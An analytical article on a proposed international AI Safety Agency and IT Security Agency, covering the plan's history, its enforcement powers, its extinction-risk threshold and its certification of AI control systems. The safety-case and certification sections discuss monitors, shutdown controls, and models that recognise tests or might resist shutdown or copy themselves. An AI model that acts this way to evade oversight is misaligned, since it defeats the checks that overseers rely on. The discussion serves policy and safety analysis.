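# The Proposed International AI Safety Agency and IT Security Agency: Mandates and Relations with Existing Regulators

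## Where the two-agency proposal comes from

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative is a plan to govern artificial intelligence worldwide through one new intergovernmental organisation, which states would create by treaty and which would hold only the powers the treaty gives it. The Trustless Computing Association, a small non-profit based in Geneva, has promoted the plan since 2023, but no state has adopted it. The organisation would have three agencies. An AI Safety Agency would set global safety standards and enforce a ban on dangerous AI. An IT Security Agency would develop and certify highly trustworthy computer systems for confidential diplomacy and for the "control subsystems" of frontier AI. These subsystems are the parts of a provider's infrastructure that govern access, updates, monitoring and shutdown for the most capable models. A Global Public Benefit AI Lab would build advanced AI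 for the member states.

Others were making similar calls at the time. In spring 2023, OpenAI cofounders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts. The association thought the IAEA too weak a model and turned instead to the American proposal that preceded it.

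### The Baruch Plan and the IAEA

On 14 June 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations that a single international authority control atomic energy. The proposal is known as the Baruch Plan, after Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it. The Trustless Computing Association's *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?* describes its main terms. An International Atomic Development Authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear research, materials, facilities and weapons worldwide. National programmes, public or private, could still have built power plants, but only under the authority's licence and oversight. The five permanent members of the Security Council and six other states would have governed the authority, and none would have had a veto. The Soviet Union answered within days with the Gromyko Plan, which called for the destruction of all nuclear weapons.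 The two governments never agreed, and the Security Council could not act without both.

The association argues that because the veto blocked the plan, states should draft an AI treaty in a forum where nobody has one. But the Soviet Union also objected to the substance of the American plan, which would have opened Soviet territory to inspection while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working. A different voting rule would not have removed that objection.

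The IAEA began work in 1957. Its two main jobs are to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to check that states do not turn nuclear material into weapons. Under its safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material and facilities. IAEA inspectors then visit the sites, count and measure the material, take samples, and install seals and cameras, and the agency compares their findings with the declaration. For most states, this duty comes from a different treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* points to the same separation between the treaty that set up the agency and the treaty that limits weapons. When the IAEA finds a breach, its board can report the state to the Security Council, but the agency cannot fine an operator or close a plant. The agency also publishes safety standards for reactors, while national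 regulators issue the licences.

*Harnessing AI Risk*, the Trustless Computing Association's first long text on AI, called the IAEA "the most fitting model" and then listed seven ways in which an AI body should differ from it. These included broader representation, more independent experts, strong deterrents to withdrawal and stronger powers to establish whether a state had broken the rules. The paper cited the states that built nuclear arsenals after the IAEA was founded, including India, Pakistan and Israel, as evidence of the agency's weakness. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those three never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA therefore never had the right to inspect all their nuclear activities. An AI agency would also be limited by what states had signed, however strong its inspectors were.

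### From a certification project to three agencies

The idea for the IT Security Agency is the older of the two and did not originate in work on AI. In 2015 the association started work on what became the Trustless Computing Certification Body, a planned international certifier for phones, servers and chips secure enough that rival governments could all trust them. "Trustless" means that users don't have to trust any single supplier or state, because outsiders can inspect the design, the manufacture and the certifier itself. Digital Watch's *Building the trustless computing certification body* (2019) reports on a Geneva session where the association's director, Rufo Guerreschi, argued that the internet's security flaws go back to design and manufacture, and that certification therefore has to cover production as well as the service. Other speakers agreed that certification was needed and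 warned that it would take strong political will.

The Trustless Computing Association launched the body in Geneva in 2021, in what its own history, *Our Journey*, calls a preliminary form. A spin-off company, TRUSTLESS.AI, raised private money to build compliant devices and closed in September 2023. The association counts more than 15 states and three intergovernmental organisations that attended its events or expressed interest. *Trustless Computing Certification Body* (2024) lists nine interested states, though neither figure is a count of members.

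That document also explains what the association calls its "pivot" of March 2023. Until then, the association had planned to start with Seevik Net, a secure device two millimetres thick that diplomats and officials would carry on the back of an ordinary phone. States hesitated, which the association attributes to their reluctance to face how exposed their communications were. Meanwhile, AI capabilities and the demand for trustworthy AI systems had both jumped. The association therefore gave priority to its control-system product, Seevik Controls, and placed the certification body inside a larger plan for AI, under the provisional name IT Security Agency. It was adapting a detailed security programme that had few customers, which helps to explain why diplomatic telephones and the shutdown controls of AI models ended up in one mandate.

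The Initiative's start date varies because different dates mark different events. The association announced it in a LinkedIn post in March 2023 and presented it publicly on 28 June 2023 at a UN event of the Community of Democracies, a group of states.

The June 2023 version had three separate organisations under a common governance framework: a Global AI Lab, an "IAEA for AI" to enforce the ban, and a body for secure IT. The association said these "could be a single IGO" but preferred three, partly because separating powers provides checks and balances. By October, the Trustless Computing Association's *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications* (2023) named the two regulators the AI Safety IGO and the IT Security IGO. In April 2024 the association described a single organisation in its submittal to a Future of Life Institute call for institutional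 designs. Its *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative*, from the same spring, sets out the three agencies in the form that the plan has kept. The later texts do not really address a drawback of the merger, which is that one organisation would both build frontier AI and decide which frontier AI is too dangerous to build. Internal rules would have to provide the separation that the 2023 version had between organisations.

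The Lab changed more than the regulators did. The June 2023 plan was for it to achieve "global supremacy" in safe AI. Member states would hand over their advanced AI assets, staff would earn double their market value, and the ban would cover dangerous AI development everywhere outside the Lab. In the 2024 text, the Lab is a joint venture of states and suitable technology firms that would cost more than $15 billion and aim for "leadership or co-leadership". Most of the money would come from project finance, backed by advance licences and orders from participating states and firms. Dividends and a share of control would go to member states and directly to their citizens. The Lab would seek a "mutual dependency" with the AI superpowers in chips and other supplies, so that neither side could easily cut the other off. The association reported highly preliminary talks with three of the five leading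 AI laboratories. The Lab is the main reason for a small state to join early, since a ban on dangerous AI offers little to a country that has no frontier developer.

### The constituent assembly

The association proposes that an assembly write the founding treaty, rather than a conference of diplomats working by consensus. Its model is the making of the United States Constitution. By its account, two states invited three more to Annapolis in 1786, the Philadelphia convention agreed on a draft by simple majority the next year, nine of thirteen ratifications were enough to bring it into force, and all thirteen states eventually joined. The association hopes that about seven varied states could hold a "Global Annapolis Convention" for AI and draw in the rest.

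Votes in the assembly would depend mainly on population and gross domestic product (GDP). The association defends the use of GDP by citing disparities in power and the more than three billion people who cannot read or have no internet connection. The assembly's mandate would include making nearly all citizens of participating states literate and connecting them to the internet by a set date, and the weight of GDP would fall to zero as that happened. Citizens would directly elect 20% of the delegates under uniform rules, and a random draw would pick another 5%. The remaining 75% would presumably come from the governments' own delegations.

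The United States and China could apply at any stage, but the membership of each would be suspended until the other joined. Under a similar rule for the certification body, the United States, China and Israel must all apply before any of them is admitted. The purpose is to keep the organisation neutral by preventing any superpower from turning it into its own bloc. But the rule also lets the United States or China keep the other out indefinitely by not joining, which restores something close to the veto that the assembly was meant to avoid.

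The timetable has the same difficulty. According to the association's autumn 2024 fact sheet for the *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative*, the participating states would set the date and rules of the assembly once there were more than 50 of them, with at least half of the world's population and GDP. The United States and China together produce over two-fifths of world output at market exchange rates. If neither counted while suspended, reaching the threshold would take most of the other large economies, such as the European Union, Japan and India.

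The American analogy has a deeper problem. The Constitution bound only the states that ratified it, even though all thirteen already shared a congress and had just fought a war together. Treaties also bind only the states that ratify them. Majority voting can stop a single government from blocking a text, but it cannot make the United States or China a party to it. The association partly concedes this. It calls the approval of the five veto powers very important and "even essential", but argues that this approval should come at the end of the process rather than be a condition for starting.

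### The Coalition, and the plan in late 2026

Since 2024 the promoters have worked mainly through the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a group of non-governmental organisations. Sources give several launch dates for it:

- **23 April 2024** belongs to a predecessor, the Coalition for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, which opened for signatures that day. The Trustless Computing Association's *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative (v.3)* (2024) notes that it had no legal status.
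- **24 June 2024** is when the association convened the present Coalition, according to its *Towards a Global Governance of AI and Digital Communications*.
- **July 2024** is the date of the first online notice, by Guerreschi, in *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI*, and the launch date that the Coalition itself still used in 2026.
- **10 September 2024** is when six founding organisations announced it jointly.
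- **18 December 2024** is the formal launch, which Guerreschi (2025), in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, mentions six weeks afterwards. A funding application puts this launch in December 2025, evidently a slip.

The plan to gather states first fell behind schedule. The association set its opening conference for March 2024, then postponed its first summit to June, then November, then December, and finally spring 2025. It had hoped for 15 to 30 states to join by November 2025.

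By then the strategy had changed. In January 2025 Guerreschi still argued that the world could not rely on China and the United States to define the treaty, although he already wanted the assembly to give them more weight. A year later he wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that a perfect treaty among 100 nations would not matter without those two, and that "it is all in the hands of two men", Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The Coalition now tries to persuade the people around Trump to support a treaty that the two countries would lead. This is a more realistic view of who has to agree, but it gives up much of what set the Initiative apart, which was its plan for smaller states to start without the superpowers.

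The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI is very small. On its fundraising page, it reports ten member organisations, one full-time director, spending of about $7,500 a month and $70,000 in funding so far, most of it from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It held a first roundtable in Washington in September 2026 and has since turned the series into private consultations. It says it has working channels to four of the twelve "power brokers" it wants to reach. It was seeking $30,000 to cover the next 90 days.

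The Coalition's main document is a 356-page Strategic Memo, which reached version 2.9 in August 2026. It is unconfirmed whether that version still names the AI Safety Agency and the IT Security Agency. *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, a funding application by Guerreschi from around the turn of 2025, includes both agencies and the Lab, and raises the Lab's budget to several hundred billion dollars. The Coalition's 2026 appeals for money and support cover the treaty and the people who could bring it about, but don't mention the agencies. The 2023 and 2024 texts are therefore still the sources to use for the two mandates.

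### Four grades of power

How much either agency would disturb existing regulators depends on the kind of power its treaty gives it. Proposals for international AI bodies differ widely on this power, which can be divided into four grades.

The weakest power is the power to advise. An advisory body studies a problem and publishes findings, which states may ignore. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Trager, 2024) describes one such body, a Commission on Frontier AI that would establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI.

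A standard-setting body writes the rules, but each state puts them into its own law and has its own regulator apply them to firms. Trager's Advanced AI Governance Organization would set norms and standards and help states implement them. It might also monitor compliance, which would take it beyond standard-setting.

A stronger body can certify or inspect national regulators. It checks whether a state's regulator applies the standard, and it can refuse or withdraw its approval. Firms still deal with their own national authority, and the pressure falls on the state.

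The strongest agencies can directly license firms, inspect them and order them to stop. The authority proposed in the Baruch Plan would have had these powers over every nuclear plant in the world. The IAEA is hard to place on the scale because its inspectors examine plants in person, as a direct regulator's would, but they do so under an agreement with the state and cannot tell the operator what to do.

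The Initiative wants an agency to "enforce a ban" on dangerous AI worldwide, which sounds like a direct regulator, and the June 2023 text included threats of embargoes and even military action against firms as well as states. But the association also commits the whole organisation to subsidiarity, the principle that a decision belongs at the lowest level able to make it well. On that principle, national regulators would keep whatever they can handle themselves.

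## What the AI Safety Agency would do

The Trustless Computing Association's 2024 plan sets out the AI Safety Agency's mandate in one sentence. The agency would write global safety standards and enforce a worldwide ban on the research, development, training and deployment of dangerous AI. The purpose is to sufficiently reduce the risks that people lose control of AI and that irresponsible or malicious states and groups severely abuse it. Most of the detail on enforcement comes from the association's longer text of June 2023, and the 2024 plan omits much of it.

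Some of the four banned activities are easier to police than others. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months in a large data centre and leaves physical traces. Deployment is visible once a firm sells access to a model, but a firm can also use a model internally without telling anyone. Development and research include small experiments, mathematics and conversations, so a ban on them covers work that one person can do at home.

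### From the 2023 ban to the 2024 ban

In June 2023 the Trustless Computing Association exempted the Lab from the ban but allowed it to build only "human-controllable AI". The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* contains a similar arrangement that defines risk levels. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, and higher-risk AI would need a licence based on common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could build very high-risk AI, and nobody could build AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until there were sufficient safety measures.

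The 2024 text no longer includes the exemption, so read literally, the ban also applies to the Lab. This is an improvement, because an exemption would have let the organisation ban its rivals' products while building the same thing itself. The 2024 text also tasks the agency with setting standards, which the 2023 text did not.

Shorter descriptions of the agency differ again. *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit* (Guerreschi, 2024) mentions "an international AI Safety Institute" alongside the Lab. National institutes of that kind test models but usually cannot forbid their release, so the name suggests a much weaker body. In its later funding application, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI wrote that the agency would "set and enforce global safety standards" but did not mention a ban. These descriptions may just be abbreviated, but a state would need to know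 which powers the agency would have before deciding whether to join.

None of the versions defines "dangerous AI". The 2023 text required certified control subsystems for "all non-banned high-risk AIs" and gave ChatGPT as an example. High-risk AI and dangerous AI are therefore different categories, and the chatbots of 2023 were permitted.

The Trustless Computing Association's April 2024 submission to the Future of Life Institute came closest to saying who would decide what counts as safe. One of the new organisation's first tasks would be to write, and regularly update, a "measurable, arbitrary definition" of safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. The definition would set the level of catastrophic risk that the organisation accepts, but the submission does not specify which organ would write it. Technical staff, a board of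 states and an assembly of citizens would probably accept different levels of risk.

The proposal also does not specify what evidence a ban would require or any route of appeal. Courts can usually review a national regulator's decisions, but treaty organisations normally have immunity from national courts. Unless the treaty created a tribunal, a firm that had spent billions on a banned model would have nowhere to contest the decision.

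Other advocates of a ban start from a limit that is easier to check. *Keep the Future Human* argues that enforceable limits should be hard and "as unambiguous as possible", and so proposes a cap on the computation that goes into a model. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that it is hard to tell benign AI from dangerous AI when verifying a treaty. A compute threshold lets a firm know in advance whether it is breaking the rule, but it also bans some harmless large models and misses some dangerous small ones. The association's approach could fit the danger more closely, but somebody would have to judge each case, and the plan has no procedure for doing so.

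### How the agency would enforce the ban

The enforcement steps range across the whole scale of advising, standard-setting, certifying regulators and directly regulating firms, and two of them go beyond it.

| Step | Where it appears | Grade of power |
|---|---|---|
| Global safety standards | 2024 | Standard-setting, if states write the standards into their own law |
| Oversight of large data centres | June 2023 | Direct regulation if the agency sends its own inspectors; certification if it checks national ones |
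| Scrutiny of advanced AI researchers | June 2023 | Direct regulation, carried out through national services |
| Coordination of intelligence and police services | June and October 2023 | Formally close to advice, since the services keep their own powers |
| Embargoes on states and firms | June 2023 | Beyond the scale: collective sanctions by member states |
| Joint military action | June 2023 | Beyond the scale: the use of force |

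Data centres are the most practical target for inspection, for reasons that the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) sets out. Frontier training needs a huge amount of computation, which has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The machines sit in large clusters that outsiders can detect. Chips are physical goods, so governments can restrict them in ways they cannot restrict data or algorithms, and computation can be counted. An inspector could therefore establish how much computing power a site has, but it is harder to tell what the site is using it for, because the same chips can train a banned model or serve a permitted one.

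A garbled sentence in the 2023 text seems to mean that the agency would extend to researchers and data centres the global surveillance that has kept terrorists and rogue states from using weapons of mass destruction at scale. The Trustless Computing Association added that researchers would not be treated as criminals but would face scrutiny like that of nuclear, bioweapons and encryption scientists. The nuclear comparison is weak because weapons scientists work in a few secure facilities and accept vetting as a condition of the job, whereas AI researchers are spread across universities, companies and open-source projects in many countries.

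Under harsher provisions in the same text, member states would make it a crime to work for AI projects abroad that are "deemed dangerous", and might introduce "a sort of 'conscription'" for AI talent. In the notes on Article IX of its draft treaty, *If Anyone Builds It* also raises the possibility of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

The agency would coordinate existing intelligence and police services rather than employ its own spies or officers. The association names Interpol, Europol, the Club of Berne and the "Five Eyes", "9 Eyes" and "14 Eyes" intelligence alliances. This role would involve little formal power. Interpol, for example, circulates requests and cannot arrest anyone. The list also conflicts with the plan's neutrality, because every group on it except Interpol is Western or European, and China belongs to none of those groups.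 An agency that began with their intelligence would know some countries in detail and depend on one bloc for information about the rest.

An embargo would work only if the states that make the embargoed goods took part. For AI, the obvious goods to embargo are advanced chips, which depend on American designs, Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Smaller states acting without those suppliers could refuse to buy a banned model but could not stop anyone from training it.

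Military action also raises a legal problem. The 2023 text mentions "surgical joint military action" like that taken by states against nuclear facilities, and cites an article in *Time* by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The UN Charter, which overrides other treaties, permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Council condemned the attack. The agency would therefore need the Council's approval for a strike. This would give the five permanent members a veto over military enforcement, although the association wanted to keep their veto out of the drafting. The 2024 text mentions neither embargoes nor force. It still refers to enforcing the ban, but does not specify what would happen to a state that ignored it.

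### One in a million per century

The only numerical limit is in the Trustless Computing Association's 2023 definition of human-controllable AI. The term covers AI systems and deployments whose estimated risk of causing human extinction or severe catastrophe, through loss of human control or "rogue human control", is below 1 in 1,000,000 over the next 100 years. Under the definition, states could agree on a "similarly miniscule" figure instead.

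The threshold of one chance in a million per century, spread evenly, is a risk of about 1 in 100 million a year. This is hundreds or thousands of times stricter than the association suggested when it compared the threshold to the risk of a supervolcano eruption. Geologists' estimates of the interval between such eruptions range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of years.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested a similar number. According to Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Russell believes society accepts a one-in-a-million annual risk of a nuclear meltdown and might accept a one-in-100-million risk of extinction from AI, about the same as the risk from an asteroid. If the AI figure is also annual, it matches the association's. Koch adds that some AI chief executives acknowledge a risk closer to one in ten, which is ten million times higher.

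Testing alone could never show that a system meets the limit. Suppose that each trial runs a system for a century and that the chance of catastrophe in a trial is p. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below one in a million, a tester needs enough clean trials to push that chance down to 5% for a system exactly at the limit:

(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 2,996,000

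That is about three million trials of a century each, or 300 million years of operation without a catastrophe, and a trial that ended in extinction would leave nobody to record it. Running a million copies at once would reduce the wait to 300 years, but the copies would not be independent trials because they would share the same flaws and the same world.

The definition also does not specify whether the limit applies to each system or to all systems combined. If each system may carry a risk of one in a million per century and the world runs a thousand systems at that limit, the combined risk is about one in a thousand per century, assuming the risks are independent. A limit on the combined risk would require the agency to divide the allowed risk among firms and states, and to refuse a new model if older ones had already used it up.

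"Rogue human control" makes the estimate even harder, because it depends on who obtains a model as well as on the model itself. The same system might pass inside a guarded laboratory and fail once thieves had copied it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

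### What a safety case could add

Other industries also have to show that disasters are very rare without waiting for them to happen. They often use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. An AI developer might argue that its model would rarely try to escape control, that monitors would usually catch an attempt, and that secure computers would usually contain any attempt the monitors missed. If each of these protections failed independently once in a hundred times, all three would fail together once in a million times.

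The argument depends almost entirely on that independence. If a single cause defeated all three protections one time in 10,000, the risk would be at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. A model that can recognise tests is a plausible common cause, since it could behave well during the safety evaluation and also learn what the monitors miss. The argument might also contain a mistake. If the chance of that is one in a thousand, and the risk would then be one in a hundred, the possible mistake alone contributes a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the limit.

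Research from 2026 gives little reason to think that a safety case could reach the required precision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, notes that the worst behaviour found in a test is only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. It concludes that established evaluation methods cannot give high-confidence assurances about worst-case risk. In one competition, participants found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products. The evaluation company Apollo Research found that Claude 4.6 remarked so often that it was being tested that the results were not reliable evidence of its alignment, meaning whether its behaviour and goals match what its developers intend.

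Casper and Mindermann describe assessing the risk of loss of control as more prediction than empirical science. Researchers can now measure some of the abilities a model would need for humans to lose control of it, such as copying itself to other computers or resisting shutdown. These measurements can show that a particular model lacks a necessary ability, but they do not give the probability of a catastrophe over the next hundred years.

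Developers' own reports don't give that kind of number either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the most elaborate public arguments of this type, with numbered claims and supporting claims about the company's models. It rates as "very unlikely" the danger that the models have severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice, and some of the supporting claims use only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Another approach is to set limits by what a model enables people to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that would stop development if a model "would uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios and the developer could not mitigate the risk. An agency could apply that test without estimating small probabilities, but it would still have to rely on judgement.

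Outside reviewers have disputed even the verbal ratings. In May 2026 the evaluation non-profit METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the company's claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's internal report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review but made no redactions. In November METR, working with much greater access to company data, accepted in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

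Even people with good access to a company's data can therefore disagree about whether it has shown a risk to be very low, and such judgments are far too imprecise to establish a risk as low as one in a million.

The effect of the ban would therefore depend on who had the burden of proof. If developers had to prove that their models did not exceed the 2023 threshold, the agency would have to ban every frontier model. If the agency had to prove that a model exceeded the threshold, it could probably ban none until something had gone badly wrong. Russell puts the burden on the developer, but the association has not said who should bear it.

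British safety regulation offers a way to regulate risk without a numerical limit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that ordinary risk assessment combines a hazard's probability with its severity, and breaks down when the severity looks infinite, as it does for extinction. Regulators can instead require a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the operator must keep reducing it until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An agency could apply this test in practice, but it measures effort, so a developer that had done everything practicable might still be running a risk that the rest of the world would refuse.

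In April 2024 the Trustless Computing Association softened its position. It accepted that proving perfect safety "may likely be impossible" and left the organisation to decide how much risk was acceptable. It had never intended the limit to stop progress. In 2023 it argued that strict rules had helped American aviation grow from 6,000 passengers in 1929 to 1.2 million in 1938, and that the Lab might one day release a superintelligence if safety research justified it. But aviation became safer largely because investigators could study each crash and regulators could change the rules before the next one. An agency trying to prevent extinction would have to get its rules right without that experience.

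### The seven criticisms of the IAEA

The Trustless Computing Association made seven criticisms of the IAEA model in June 2023:

1. The IAEA's statute leaves out the intelligence services that do much of the work against proliferation, so nobody has reconciled their role with civil liberties.
2. Twelve self-selected countries negotiated the statute, and an AI body needs a more representative group of founders.
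3. An AI body needs more independent experts, alongside those from security services and large AI firms.
4. The United States, China and Israel should have less control. States should negotiate in a neutral place, share the costs more evenly and pay a very high price for leaving.
5. Citizens' assemblies and large membership associations should take part in creating and running the body.
6. The body needs more power, independence and openness in deciding whether a state has broken the rules.
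7. States should create the agency and the treaty it verifies in a single process.

The criticism about representation is overstated. Twelve countries prepared the IAEA's statute, but a conference of 81 states approved it unanimously in October 1956. Those 81 were most of the independent states of the time, and more than the 50 the association itself wants before it sets a date for its assembly.

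In October 2023 the Trustless Computing Association went further, crediting "a loose coordination among intelligence agencies" rather than the IAEA with most of the work of countering proliferation, especially in the early decades. This is plausible for the years before 1970, when there was no Non-Proliferation Treaty for inspectors to check. But the association's own example of Iraq suggests the opposite. It blames the IAEA for failing to stop the United States from persuading the Security Council in 2003 that Iraq had nuclear weapons. The Council was not persuaded and never authorised the war, and the IAEA's director told it that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The inspectors were right despite contrary intelligence, which is an argument for giving an AI agency its own inspectors and treating national intelligence with caution.

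The association makes a better case for a stronger judge of breaches. It complains that Washington and Moscow left most non-proliferation treaties by accusing each other of violations that no outside body could confirm. Both are still parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the description fits some of their arms-control agreements, such as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of a breach. The IAEA had no role in that treaty, so the treaty's collapse is little evidence of the IAEA's weaknesses, but it shows what can happen when a treaty has no neutral judge.

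Two of the proposed remedies have drawbacks that the association does not discuss. Severe consequences for leaving would keep members in, but would also give a cautious government a reason not to join. Combining the agency with the treaty would bind every member to the same rules, but keeping the two separate has been useful in nuclear regulation. India, Pakistan and Israel accept IAEA inspections at some of their facilities even though they have not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A combined AI organisation would lose this partial access to countries outside the treaty.

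### Surveillance and concentrated power

An agency able to enforce a worldwide ban might itself be dangerous. The proposed agency would help monitor researchers, pool the work of intelligence services and decide which models could exist, and it would belong to an organisation that also built frontier models. The Trustless Computing Association said in April 2024 that the organisation might keep exclusive control of one or a few of the most capable systems, and hoped that it would become a "beneficial, federal, democratic and resilient singleton". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. If the wrong people took control of such an organisation, there might be no rival strong enough to correct it.

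In 2023 the Trustless Computing Association acknowledged that its new organisations could become "a sort of global dictatorship or oligarchy", could fail to stop superintelligence, or could provoke a nuclear conflict with a power that opposed them. Its main protection against these risks is the quality of the founding process, backed by separation of powers, subsidiarity and a new constitutional assembly about every ten years.

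It also replies that the surveillance already exists, so the world does not need "a new or deeper global surveillance apparatus" but should "deeply democratize the existing one" by making it accountable to all citizens and states. In 2024, Guerreschi credited the security agencies with helping to prevent nuclear war, but criticised both Chinese surveillance and what he called a similar American apparatus aimed at foreigners. The Trustless Computing Association argued in its open call that without a global organisation, a handful of states and their security agencies would try to control AI on their own. It said they would probably fail, because AI spreads too easily, and would gather immense unaccountable power in the attempt.

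The 2023 plan would deepen surveillance by extending it to AI researchers as a group. Refusing to create the agency would not dismantle the Five Eyes or end China's monitoring of its citizens, but the plan gives the agency no stated power to make the existing services more accountable. National laws, budgets and secret intelligence-sharing agreements govern those services. To democratise them, the agency would need to inspect their files, hear complaints and stop unlawful operations. Coordination without such powers could make the services more effective but no more accountable.

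The Trustless Computing Association argues that its process can increase freedom, democracy and safety together, without trading one for another, as it believes the American states did when they federated in 1787. Many Americans feared that the new federal government would threaten their liberties, and the states ratified the Bill of Rights in 1791 in response. The association refers to civil rights in general terms, but its descriptions of the agency list no rights that a researcher could assert against the agency.

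The Trustless Computing Association's sense of urgency also weakens the democratic reply. In October 2023 it suggested that "just a few key nations, companies and intelligence agencies" might have to move first, temporarily, to start enforcing drastic safety measures worldwide. The October text set no date or condition for ending this arrangement, and the association's open call condemned a similar one six months later. By 2026 Guerreschi was naming "authoritarian capture" as one of the two disasters a treaty must prevent, while asking the United States and China to lead the drafting. He had criticised both governments' surveillance, yet they would have the most influence over how much of it the agency inherited.

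Narrowing the agency's powers would address more of the objection than improving its founding assembly would. An agency that oversaw only large data centres would mostly count chips and check how they were used, and could leave individual researchers alone. But it would miss dangerous work that needed little computation, and it would miss more of it as algorithms improved.

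## What the IT Security Agency would do

Data centre inspectors depend on logs, access controls and monitoring software to show what the chips have been doing. These records are weak evidence if a rival state might have tampered with the systems, and the promoters propose the IT Security Agency to address this problem. The Trustless Computing Association's 2024 plan gives the agency a mandate covering social media and other critical infrastructure, as well as diplomacy and frontier AI.

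The agency would certify systems it had helped develop. Certifiers usually keep development and certification separate, because a body that has spent most of its budget on a product has a strong reason to pass it.

### Why rival states might need it

The Trustless Computing Association accepts that leading AI developers use state-of-the-art and even military-grade controls, but it objected in October 2024 that these do not inspire "equal confidence across different geopolitical alliances". Suppose an American developer gives Chinese inspectors a log showing that it shut down a banned model at noon. The log comes from an American server running American software on an American-designed chip, and the inspectors cannot rule out that somebody altered one of them. American inspectors in Shanghai would have the same problem. A certificate from either government would not help, so the association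 wants a certifier whose work both governments can watch.

Ministers and diplomats have a similar problem because they lack secure devices that work across alliances, so they save frank conversations for meetings in person. In 2023 the Trustless Computing Association cited a remark by Liechtenstein's ambassador to the UN that Covid had caused a two-year delay to the "veto initiative", the rule that the General Assembly must debate every Security Council veto. The association took the delay as evidence that remote channels could not carry sensitive negotiations, but the pandemic also disrupted governments in many ways that secure devices would not have fixed.

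The association also wanted states to use the new devices while they negotiated the AI treaty. But that treaty would create the agency that certifies them, so the first negotiators would have to trust uncertified devices or rely on the association's own certification body.

These arguments support a neutral certifier more than a separate agency. With a separate agency, the AI Safety Agency would not be certifying the equipment it relies on for evidence. This is a benefit, but a state that distrusted the parent organisation would probably distrust both agencies.

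### Control systems and diplomatic phones

Seevik Controls, the product for AI, would be a small, secure computer platform for the most sensitive tasks around a model. The Trustless Computing Association lists these tasks as compliance systems, access controls, security monitoring, firmware upgrades and "AI value systems". Under the June 2023 text, certified systems would handle adversarial testing and check updates before release. While a model was running, they would apply lists of allowed and blocked actions and monitor it in real time, and audits would follow. They would also scan users' conversations with the model for serious crimes, keep the data for a limited time and let auditors see it in anonymised form. Both chatbots and the AI that runs social media feeds would have to use certified systems.

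Secure hardware would help with some of these tasks much more than others. A well-built computer can reliably check a firmware update, because the digital signature is either valid or not. Monitoring a model's behaviour requires judgement, and the monitor is often another AI model. Certification could show that nobody had tampered with the monitor, but not that it would recognise a dangerous action. *Case for a Trustless Computing Certification Body* (Guerreschi and Dhawan, 2018) avoids this problem by proposing to certify only the "most critical deterministic sub-systems" of advanced AI, meaning the parts that always give the same output for the same input.

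A certified shutdown switch works only on the machines connected to it, so it would have no effect on a copy of the model in another data centre.

Seevik Net, the product for diplomacy, combines a multinational cloud service with the thin device that the association designed before it turned to AI. Diplomats, heads of state, scientists, journalists and activists would get the device first. The association hopes to eventually sell it to everyone, at a marginal cost below CHF 200, as the basis of a public communication network that would gradually replace today's messaging apps and social media. In the meantime, the agency would issue interim rules for AI and social media firms.

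### How a system would earn its certificate

The certification rules are in the Trustless Computing Association's *Trustless Computing Paradigms*, last updated in May 2024. The short version assumes attackers would spend tens of millions of dollars to corrupt the supply chain, but the full version assumes hundreds of millions.

The strictest rules cover "critical" components. A component is critical if proven isolation techniques cannot contain its flaws. For example, a camera app that runs in a sealed compartment is not critical, because a flaw in it does limited harm. The processor is critical because it keeps the compartment sealed.

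A supplier would first have to publish the source code, compiler, firmware and full hardware designs of every critical component. For a processor, the designs would include the files from which engineers generate the circuit. Anyone could inspect all of this material without signing a confidentiality agreement.

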